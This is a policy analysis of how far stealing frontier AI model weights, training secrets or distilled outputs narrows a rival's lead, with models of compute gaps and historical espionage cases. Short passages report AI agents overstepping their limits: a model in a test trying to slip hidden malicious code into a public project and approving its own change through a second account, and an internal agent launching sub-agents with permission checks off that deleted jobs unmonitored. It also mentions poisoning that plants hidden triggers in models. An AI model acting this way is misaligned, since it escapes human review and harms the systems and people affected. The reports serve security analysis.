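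The task force wants laboratories to do the slow work early, such as constructing secure buildings and ordering special hardware, so that from 2028 or 2029 they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until they switched, they would avoid most of the daily friction of working under SL5. But a laboratory would have to recognise at least six months ahead that it will need SL5, and a spy might steal its models before the switch is complete.

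### Why companies buy too little

A company weighs the cost of security against its own losses from a theft, which may be much smaller than the country's. In an invented example, a theft would cost the company $10 billion and the rest of the country $40 billion, and a $2 billion security programme would reduce the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The company would reject the programme because it would avoid only $1 billion of its own losses on average, but the government would want it because the country as a whole would avoid $5 billion. The difference could be larger in practice, because a state that steals a model for its military or its own AI research may never take customers from the company.

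Competition between American companies makes this worse. A company that accepts the delays may lose customers and staff to a less careful rival, and it cannot protect the national lead alone. If three companies have equally good models and each faces an independent 20 percent chance of theft in a year, a foreign state has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one model. If one company makes itself completely secure, at great expense, that chance falls only to 36 percent.

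The threat of weight theft is likely to grow. Anthropic's risk report notes that companies are adding computing sites run by providers with uneven security, which gives attackers more targets. It also argues that stealing weights becomes more attractive as laboratories check their customers more carefully and defend against distillation, the copying of a model's outputs. If laboratories succeed in blocking distillation, a determined state could therefore try to steal the weights instead.

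### What a government could add

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues for public investment in protections that no single company can justify commercially. The invented figures above support this, since $2 billion from taxpayers would buy $5 billion worth of safety. The obvious objection is that the money would go to some of the richest companies in the world, which might cut their own security budgets in response. Several contributors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. RAND therefore had independent reviewers check the paper.

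Intelligence agencies may know which laboratories a foreign service is targeting and how, but companies cannot buy this classified information. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief before the White House's 2025 AI plan, proposes secret briefings like those that operators of critical infrastructure already get. Rosen also wants laboratories to have classified threat assessments. However, every briefing risks exposing how the agency learned the secret, and the people who hear it need clearance. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, so this requirement would exclude some of the most useful people.

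Legal requirements would address the competition problem most directly, because every American company would have to accept the same delays. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that the government should make sure protections are in place before companies build sufficiently capable systems. According to Mehta, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

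A duty would not slow Chinese companies, however, so meeting it would still set the leader back by months. A law would also have to define what counts as secure. RAND warns that a fixed list can draw attention away from a company's particular weaknesses, and a list can go out of date quickly. If the law required SL5 today, laboratories would not know how to comply. Requiring them to reach SL3 and have an outsider test their security seems easier to defend, since experts mostly agree on what SL3 involves, but the weights would still be exposed to capable states. A government has a stronger case for going further if it wants to keep a rival from catching up easily during a pause, though a more secure lead might also encourage that government to race.

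### AI in attack and defence

A model that finds flaws in software can help both defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups already used Claude. Models can also attack without a spy directing them. In July 2026, AISI ran one exercise 122 times, using several models with internet access and their usual safeguards turned off. According to rud.is, ten runs ended in actions against real targets. In the worst case, a model tried to add hidden malicious code to a public software project, using a second account to approve its own change.

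Leading laboratories have some advantage as defenders because they get the best models first and can search their own systems for flaws before anyone else has an equal tool. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release and offered it by invitation through Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. AI can shorten the search for flaws, but someone still has to install the fix on every machine. RAND notes that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw on an employee's home computer for which a fix had existed for more than two years.

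Anthropic, which has a close view of both attackers and defences, expects attackers' abilities to improve faster than defences mature. The cases so far neither confirm nor refute this forecast, because they show that AI already helps attackers but not how many attacks it has helped to stop.

Laboratories also create a new risk when they let AI agents work on their internal systems. At Anthropic, an agent with an open-ended task on a highly sensitive cluster started more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered the agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes this was a mistake, and it has since added controls that would very likely have prevented it. A foreign service that steered such an agent would have had much of an insider's access without recruiting one.

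## How much of the gap a stolen model closes

How far a state catches up by stealing a rival's model weights depends on three numbers. Before the theft, the state is *G* months behind the leader. The stolen model may be *a* months older than the leader's best. The thief then needs *d* months to put the copy to use, while the leader keeps improving.

Suppose a follower is 7 months behind the leader (G), steals a model 1 month older than the leader's best (a), and gets it running in 2 months (d). The follower is then a + d = 3 months behind, so the theft has closed G − (a + d) = 4 months of the gap. If a + d were as large as G, the theft would not narrow the gap, because the follower's own best model would be at least as good by then.

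What happens next depends on what the thief can do with the copy. If the thief can only run it, the copy never improves. The thief's own programme, if it advances as fast as the leader's, reaches the stolen model's level 6 months after the theft. The thief starts using the copy in month 2, so it helps for 4 months, and then the gap returns to 7 months.

If the thief can build on the copy, by training it further and developing successors from it, the gain lasts. If it then progresses as fast as the leader, the gap stays at 3 months. But a follower with fewer chips will probably be slower. At 0.6 of the leader's speed, its gap grows by 0.4 months every month. A year after the theft the gap is 7.8 months, slightly more than the 7 months before the theft, but without the theft it would have been 11.8 months.

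| Gap in months (illustrative) | At the theft | 2 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, no theft | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Equal speed, thief only runs the copy | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Equal speed, thief builds on the copy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 speed, no theft | 7 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.6 speed, thief only runs the copy | 7 | 3 | 7 | 11.8 |
| 0.6 speed, thief builds on the copy | 7 | 3 | 4.6 | 7 |

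A stolen copy also stays useful for longer if the thief's own programme is slow. A thief that progresses at 0.6 of the leader's speed needs 10 months to reach the stolen model's level by itself, so a copy it can only run helps for 8 months instead of 4.

The result is sensitive to all three numbers. If the gap is 4 months, the lowest of the measured averages, the same theft closes 1 month of it. If the real gap is 9 months because American laboratories hold back their newest models, and the thief takes the newest one (a = 0), the theft closes 7 months.

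The delay d is the hardest number to estimate. CAISI, the American testing centre, needed about three weeks at most to load and test GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had released that model for others to use. A stolen file may come without instructions. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online discussion, one participant suggests that the file would at least list the model's tables of numbers and their sizes, and would probably name them. That would help engineers reconstruct the program that runs the model. Running it on Huawei's chips would take more work, because Huawei's software is much less mature than that of Nvidia, the leading American chip company.

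Copying a stolen model out can take longer than getting it to run. At the one megabit per second that RAND's strict data limit might allow, copying a terabyte takes about three months. In the example, that delay would raise the gap at first use from 3 months to 6, so the theft would narrow the gap by only 1 month.

A careful thief may also want to check the stolen model for traps. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) cites studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. He adds that code leaked from Anthropic in 2026 included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A state that planned to use a stolen model in its armed forces would have good reason to spend weeks testing it.

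### Chips and skill

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes AI progress with a simple model, p = f(b), where p is an AI model's performance, b is the compute used to train it, and f is the efficiency of the developer's methods. Stealing weights gives the thief one finished model with performance p, and stealing training secrets gives it the leader's f, but neither gives it more training compute.

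Better methods let a small developer reach last year's performance more cheaply, but they also let a large developer reach performance no one has had before. Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that every developer gets each improvement at the same time, which is about what perfect espionage would achieve. Even then, the developer with the most compute still leads. Its advantage fades only when extra performance stops being useful, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Frontier models still seem far from that point in cyber operations or AI research.

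The United States has much more compute than China, although the ratio depends on what one counts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share lower, at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025.

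Smuggled chips may explain most of the difference. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the median would add about 4 percentage points to China's share.

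The imbalance is greater in the production of new chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The ratio between the companies' output is not the ratio between the two countries' supplies, because Nvidia sells to many countries and some of its chips reach China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites an Institute for Progress projection that the United States will add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with it.

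A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many copies of the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills the memory of about 13 H100s and needs a few more for the text it is working on. Suppose each running copy takes 16 chips. A leader with a million chips can run 62,500 copies, while a thief with 100,000 chips can run 6,250. Each of the thief's copies is as good as the leader's, but the thief needs about a year to do work that the leader can do in five weeks.

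For some purposes, 6,250 copies are plenty. Breaking into a few hundred carefully chosen networks takes far less computing than serving millions of users. Lohn thinks China's reasons to steal are growing, partly because the best models are starting to give an advantage in cybersecurity and partly because a state that cannot buy access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos has to steal it to learn what it can do. Four months with such a model could be very valuable to a spy agency, even if the national gap then returned to 7 months.

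A government could also concentrate its country's chips on one project. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.2 million by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the top laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so national totals are a poor guide to what any one project has. Beijing could give a stolen model far more chips than a single Chinese company has, but other Chinese companies would then have fewer for their own models and customers.

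Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimates. Rented chips are useful for the companies' own models but less so for a stolen one. An intelligence service would take a considerable risk by loading stolen American weights onto a foreign cloud company's servers, where the owner or an American agency might find them.

Training a successor takes many chips running together for a long time. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 24 times as large. A run of that size would occupy Horinger for more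 than five months. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 would finish it in 12 days.

Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A thief could skip some of these experiments by stealing training secrets, but few by stealing model weights.

The stolen file also lacks the skill of the engineers who built the model. Lohn compares AI to the machines that print the most advanced chips. These machines are hard to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience that exists mostly in engineers' minds. He expects this protection to weaken as companies write down more of their working knowledge for AI agents to use, because a thief can copy written knowledge.

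China is much better placed than most potential thieves to understand a stolen model. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, emphasises that Moonshot AI's founder earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google and Meta, while DeepSeek reportedly hired mostly Chinese-trained researchers. Engineers who have built a model only seven months behind the frontier would probably understand most of what they found in a stolen one.

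They have also been quick to reproduce American advances without stealing weights. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several laboratories had their own versions within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI adds that even a laboratory that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the rival would move further ahead. Stolen secrets therefore also have a delay d, which is probably longer than the delay for weights.

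A Chinese thief would therefore probably fall somewhere between the two cases in the table. It has the people to build on a stolen model and enough chips to train it further, but not enough chips to keep up with the leader through several new generations of models. What it can do also depends on whether it steals training secrets along with the weights.

### Stolen models as AI researchers

The calculation so far does not include the research that models themselves now do. Because of this research, a stolen model could increase the thief's speed as well as its level. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI is using an unreleased model that makes its research five times as fast. A state that stole this model could speed up its own research too, and might overtake the leader. He thinks a stolen unreleased model may not be worth much without this effect.

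Judging by the laboratories' figures for 2026, models are taking on more of this work very quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

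An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results.

Even if Anthropic's figure is right, it implies only a limited speedup. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If a stolen model gave this full speedup to a thief working at 0.6 of the leader's speed, the thief's speed would rise to about 0.81 of the leader's. In the earlier example, the thief would be 4.9 months behind the leader a year after the theft, instead of 7. This is a real gain, but not enough for the thief to overtake the leader. The estimate could be too low if models also help people with the other 74 percent, or too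 high because supervising a model takes time.

Part of this gain is available without theft, because the thief's own models can also help with research. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, according to CNAS. The gain from theft therefore depends on how much better the stolen model is at research. The difference could be large, since Anthropic's figure rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, about the length of the gap between the countries. Some of that rise may have come from Anthropic reorganising its work around Claude rather than from better models, and a thief would have to do the same.

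After a theft, the leader still has the same model or a better one, and can run many more copies of it. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the research gains from running more AI were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", though they probably would be within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments, in addition to the chips they run on.

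In a more extreme example, automation makes the leader five times as fast as today, while the thief has a tenth as many copies and only doubles its speed, from 0.6 to 1.2. In the year after the theft, the leader makes 60 months of progress, measured at today's pace. The thief spends the first two months setting up the copy and ends the year 49 months behind. Without the theft, and with no comparable help from its own models, it would be 60 months behind. The theft narrows the final gap by 11 months, compared with 4.8 in the example without automation, but the gap still grows much wider.

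The outcome depends heavily on how much the number of copies matters. Research often involves steps that have to happen in order, so ten times as many researchers rarely make it go ten times as fast. If a tenth of the copies were enough to give the thief the full fivefold gain, its speed would rise to 3 and it would end the year 31 months behind. A single theft would then be worth 29 months of today's progress. If experiments take most of the time, the leader's extra chips matter more and the theft is worth less.

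These numbers are invented, and nobody has observed a fivefold increase in the speed of AI research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals a model from a leading American company before the company reaches a tenfold increase in 2027, but a scenario is not evidence that either will happen. The illustration still suggests that a stolen model becomes much more valuable as models take over more research, and that a thief has to use it quickly. At five times today's pace, a two-month delay sets the thief back by what would now be ten months of progress.

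### One theft, repeated theft and distillation

A stolen model falls further behind the leader's newest one over time, so a thief that can only run copies has to keep stealing new ones. With the earlier numbers, each copy is 3 months behind when the thief starts using it. If the thief steals a new model every four months, its gap ranges from 3 to 7 months and averages 5. Stealing one every two months narrows the range to 3 to 5 months and lowers the average to 4. The thief may also be able to put later models to use faster, because it can adapt the software it wrote for the first copy.

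A thief that can build on the models it steals needs fewer thefts to stay equally close to the leader. If it advances at 0.6 of the leader's speed and steals one model a year, its gap grows from 3 months to 7.8 before the next copy is running, and averages 5.4. A thief that only runs its copies would have to steal one every four or five months to keep about the same average gap.

Repeated theft requires lasting access. Banerjee notes that laboratories would tighten security after discovering a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, although he would not be surprised if the attacker got many. An attacker that expects only one chance could wait for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, but the laboratory might fix the vulnerability first.

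Distillation is closer to a continuous flow, because Chinese companies can start distilling a new American model as soon as it is on sale. Anthropic's February report attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek in total. Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that Anthropic later counted more than 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 23 million from Moonshot AI between May and July. Anthropic also said that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought stored conversations with Claude from outside suppliers.

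It is harder to tell how much all this improves the Chinese models. Epoch AI has collected some evidence, but it is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones based on Alibaba's Qwen, a version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition test, compared with 79.8 for R1, but a version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. The American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, partly through distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of several across a broad range of skills, but probably not by a factor of ten.

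Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to a 3.3-fold one, worth about 6 to 13 months on the same scale. The measured gap of about 7 months is within that range. By this rough calculation, distillation would keep the follower 6 to 11 months closer than it would otherwise be, more than the 4 months the single theft closed.

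That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since it combines a blogger's rule of thumb with a cautious guess. It also assumes that distillation alone explains how a follower keeps up with less compute. Toner told the Senate that several other factors are at least as important, including innovation by Chinese engineers. According to CNAS, a proper measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, in runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not keep paying for distillation if it did not work. This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but weak evidence of how much.

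A thief with the weights can also distill the stolen model privately, with nobody to block its accounts, and this takes few chips. Generating 100 billion tokens, about as many as MiniMax may have obtained from Claude, takes about 2 × 10²² operations with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Horinger could do this in a few hours, even if its chips ran at 3 percent of their peak speed. A chip shortage that prevents a thief from running millions of copies of a stolen model is therefore much less of an obstacle to using that model to improve the thief's own.

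Copying a model's answers, known as distillation, has limits as a way to catch up. Epoch AI points out that a model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. The follower still needs chips and training environments for that. Distillation also can't begin until a model is released. If a laboratory holds a model back for six months, companies that distil from it start with a model that is already six months old, while a spy could have taken the weights on the day training ended.

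## What earlier spying did to technological leads

Any estimate of what stealing a model's weights would achieve depends on assumed numbers, but older cases of spying provide some real data. The Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb, East Germany stole industrial secrets from West Germany for decades, and China has tried for years to match American fighter aircraft.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

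The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British help. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British team on the project. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. He had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence since 1941.

Fuchs's most valuable reports were about the plutonium bomb. In the simpler uranium bomb, a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. A plutonium bomb built this way would start reacting too early and blow itself apart before most of the plutonium had released its energy. Scientists at Los Alamos instead surrounded a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeezed it from all sides at once. In June 1945, a month before the first American test, Fuchs gave his courier a description of this bomb with a sketch and the main dimensions.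 Theodore Hall, an American physicist who first contacted the Soviets in 1944, separately told them about the same method. Soviet scientists could compare the two accounts to check that neither was meant to mislead them.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. It was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had a design of their own, but Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the project, wanted one he knew would work. The physicists' design, tested in 1951, was lighter and nearly twice as powerful.

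In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean spying saved it roughly two years. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that spying had saved at least 18 months. Nobody can check these estimates directly, and the committee wrote during a spy scare without access to Soviet records, but the two are fairly close. If spying saved two years, it cut the Soviet lag by about a third, from six years to four.

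The Soviet Union had the bomb's design before the Americans tested it, but still needed four years to build one. The main obstacle was getting enough uranium and plutonium. The country had little uranium in 1945 and had to open mines in Central Asia and in occupied eastern Europe. Soviet search teams also found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reportedly said this find saved about a year; spying saved perhaps twice as much time. The first reactor for making plutonium started up in the Urals in June 1948, and a chemical plant then had to separate the plutonium from the used uranium. Several hundred thousand people worked on the project, many of them prisoners.

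The Soviets also learned a good deal without spying. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could work. A few days later the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history that left out the bomb's design but described the methods that had succeeded in producing its fissile material.

### How the United States reacted

The United States first reacted to atomic spying three years before the Soviet test. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a spy ring in Canada. The news broke in February 1946, while Congress was debating a law on atomic energy. In March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had given the Soviets small samples of uranium.

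President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It made almost all information about atomic weapons secret by default and stopped the government from sharing it with any other country, including Britain, which had worked on the bomb during the war and had secret promises of further cooperation that few members of Congress knew about. The spy scandal clearly made the law stricter. An early draft's section on the "dissemination" of information was headed "control" in the final law. But many in Congress wanted to keep the bomb an American monopoly, so some secrecy law was likely even without the scandal.

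The law came too late to protect the design, and much of the harm fell on Britain, an ally. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and full cooperation with the United States did not resume until 1958. Fuchs had meanwhile returned to Britain and was spying from its atomic research centre.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous atomic plants. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs once international controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto. In December the commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet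 Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement it was never carried out.

Spying probably had little to do with the Baruch Plan's failure. The two sides disagreed about who should disarm first, about the veto and about letting inspectors into a closed country, and within two weeks of Hiroshima Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The stolen design may have made him more confident that the programme would succeed, and so less interested in a deal. The Canadian affair also made Americans more suspicious. But even without spies, Stalin would have had strong reasons to end the American monopoly.

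The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 shocked Washington because the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. On 3 September an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion, and within weeks several physicists and officials were urging Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, which was expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb. The government's main scientific advisers on atomic weapons, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed this, but Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead.

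Fuchs had confessed in Britain a week earlier, but Truman seems to have heard about it only after making his decision. The decision was therefore a response to the Soviet bomb. Because Fuchs had taken part in early discussions of the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, his confession made American military planners fear that the Soviets had a head start. They asked for an all-out effort, and in March Truman gave the programme the highest urgency. The ideas Fuchs had passed on about the hydrogen bomb later turned out not to work. His arrest also derailed talks on restoring atomic cooperation with Britain.

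Spying also indirectly affected the January decision. If it brought the Soviet test forward by two years, it probably brought the American response forward too, whether or not anyone in Washington knew about Fuchs. A theft can speed up a race simply by making the rival's progress look faster than expected.

### East German spies in West German industry

Because the Soviet bomb was a single project, historians cannot cleanly separate the effect of spying from everything else the Soviets did. East Germany left much better data. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, logged each piece of scientific and technical information that arrived from the West, with the date, the informant's code name and some keywords. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate how the spying affected East German industry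 between 1970 and 1989.

The records cover 189,725 items. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper explains how they used the keywords to link 151,627 of these to 16 branches of industry. About two-thirds concerned computers and electronics. For each branch they also calculated total factor productivity, A, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, their main equation is:

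change in log(A_West / A_East) over three years = β × (items received / East German output) + controls

The estimated β is −0.049, and the negative sign means that the productivity gap narrowed after more information came in. The controls include both countries' patent applications, as a rough measure of research, and the initial size of the gap. The equation also accounts for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected all industries in the same year.

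Because the Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, Glitz and Meyersson made two more estimates. One used only informants who were already in place in 1970, and the other used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both showed a larger effect than the main estimate. They also checked whether the stolen information was linked to productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other countries that never received it. Only Luxembourg showed even a weak link, and it went in the opposite direction. With 18 countries, one or two such results are about what chance would produce.

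The published study estimates that, without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 version of the study estimated that the ratio would have been only about 6 percent lower. Because the estimate roughly doubled between versions, it suggests that spying helped noticeably but doesn't justify much confidence in the exact figure.

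The working paper also shows how differently things went in electronics:

| West German productivity as a multiple of East German | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without spying (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 industries | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

East Germany's electronics industry received far more stolen information than any other industry, but it still fell further behind the West. Western companies were improving their products so quickly that spying only slowed the decline. Of the industries in the study, electronics is probably the most like AI.

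The Stasi gave its "very valuable" rating to only 2.8 percent of the items it graded, and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. The average and merely "valuable" items, the great majority, had no measurable effect. In *Spies* (2024), a Hoover Institution talk on the same archive, the economist Milan Quentel estimated that the top 5 percent of spies supplied around 60 to 70 percent of the high-value information.

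East Germany also gained most in the industries where it was already closest to the West. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, the estimated effect of spying was about twelve times as large as in the quarter with the largest gap, where it was not statistically significant. This is probably because engineers can use a stolen document only if they already nearly understand the technology it describes. That should worry American AI laboratories, whose Chinese rivals are only months behind.

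### What stealing did to the thief's own research

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper's simulation, this lost research cancelled roughly a quarter of what East Germany gained from spying. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because a company that copies a technology cannot easily patent it but may still be doing plenty of research. But the Stasi boasted of how much research money it had saved the economy.

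The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent years in the same archives, thinks the spying ultimately failed. In *The Seductions of Snooping*, Gudrais quotes her view that "a scientific establishment based on pirated and cloned technology can never be a leader". One of her examples is the one-megabit memory chip. The East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, and spies delivered several of them in 1988, but East Germany never caught up in chips. Meyersson is more positive about the returns from spying but reaches a similar conclusion about leadership. According to OODA Loop, he called espionage "a way to keep up".

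Later work on individual East German companies found slightly better results from spying. A seminar summary from ZEW, a German economic research institute, reports that companies that received more stolen information became more productive and were more likely to be privatised successfully after German reunification. So the companies seem to have learned something that was still useful after the spying ended.

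It is unclear how far this applies to China's AI companies. East Germany had a planned economy, and its state companies could send the Stasi wish lists instead of competing with one another. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and publish original research, so they have more reason to keep inventing. But the Fudan researcher who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on "shortcuts" was describing much the same danger.

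The East German study also provides little evidence of how spying affects the victim. West Germany exposed few of the spies, and its own productivity growth did not suffer, probably because the two countries' companies hardly competed in the same markets. American and Chinese companies do compete, and *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) found much more damage in 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies. China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of the cases in its data. Revenue and research spending at the targeted companies fell by about 40 percent within five years. Companies targeted by spies who failed to deliver anything saw no such fall, which is good evidence that the thefts caused the damage.

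If a theft makes the leader do less research, the lead shrinks both because the thief advances and because the leader slows down. But AI may be an exception, at least for now. Google has greatly increased its spending on AI since Linwei Ding copied its files. Kao and Tadepalli found the largest losses in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology is likely to stay valuable for longer. AI laboratories, by contrast, spend enormous sums on research and replace their models every few months.

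### Are modern weapons too complex to copy?

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that a country can no longer catch up cheaply in the most advanced weapons by copying what works and skipping the leader's mistakes. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that it can, and Gilli and Gilli agree that this was true around 1900. But weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Every part has to work with the others, and in a modern jet engine a gap that is wrong by a tenth of a millimetre can cause serious trouble.

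This complexity makes copying harder. The copier needs an advanced industry of its own to use the stolen designs. It also needs know-how that is missing from the designs because engineers learn it through years of building and fixing things. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

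In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete. Germany had comparable ships in service within about four years, even though many conditions were against it. China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even though it had more in its favour than Germany had, including global trade in components and large-scale cyber espionage. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, at first with Russian engines.

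The two cases differ in more than the complexity of the weapon. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China in the 1990s was still poor and far behind in aviation. The contrast could therefore reflect how far behind each country started, which is also what mattered in East Germany. Spying may also have helped China even though its copy was slow, since it might have taken even longer without it.

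The defence scholar Robert Farley accepted much of the argument as it applied to very advanced weapons. But he objected in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that many technologies that matter in war, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that China's difficulties went well beyond stealth and included engines and aerospace software.

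Other analysts think foreign technology matters more. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing technology from abroad, though it agrees that advanced technology is hard to copy. A witness before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributed China's better weapons to stronger manufacturing combined with access to foreign technology, partly through espionage. These views are compatible with a weaker version of Gilli and Gilli's claim, in which stolen designs mainly help countries that can already nearly build the weapon themselves.

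### From designs to weights

The Soviets still had to build a bomb from the design they stole, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. The argument about know-how is therefore much weaker for weights. Nobody can fully explain how a large model works, but training has stored its abilities in the file, and a thief can use them without understanding them. Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars whom Gilli and Gilli criticise, warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable", a word that fits weights better than fighter aircraft.

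Building the next model still takes know-how, and in that respect is much more like building a jet engine than copying a file. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies more to stolen training secrets than to stolen weights.

Chips play roughly the part for a stolen AI model that uranium and reactors played for the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had no plutonium in 1945 and had to create an industry to make it, but China already has chips, so it would not have to wait four years for its first working copy.

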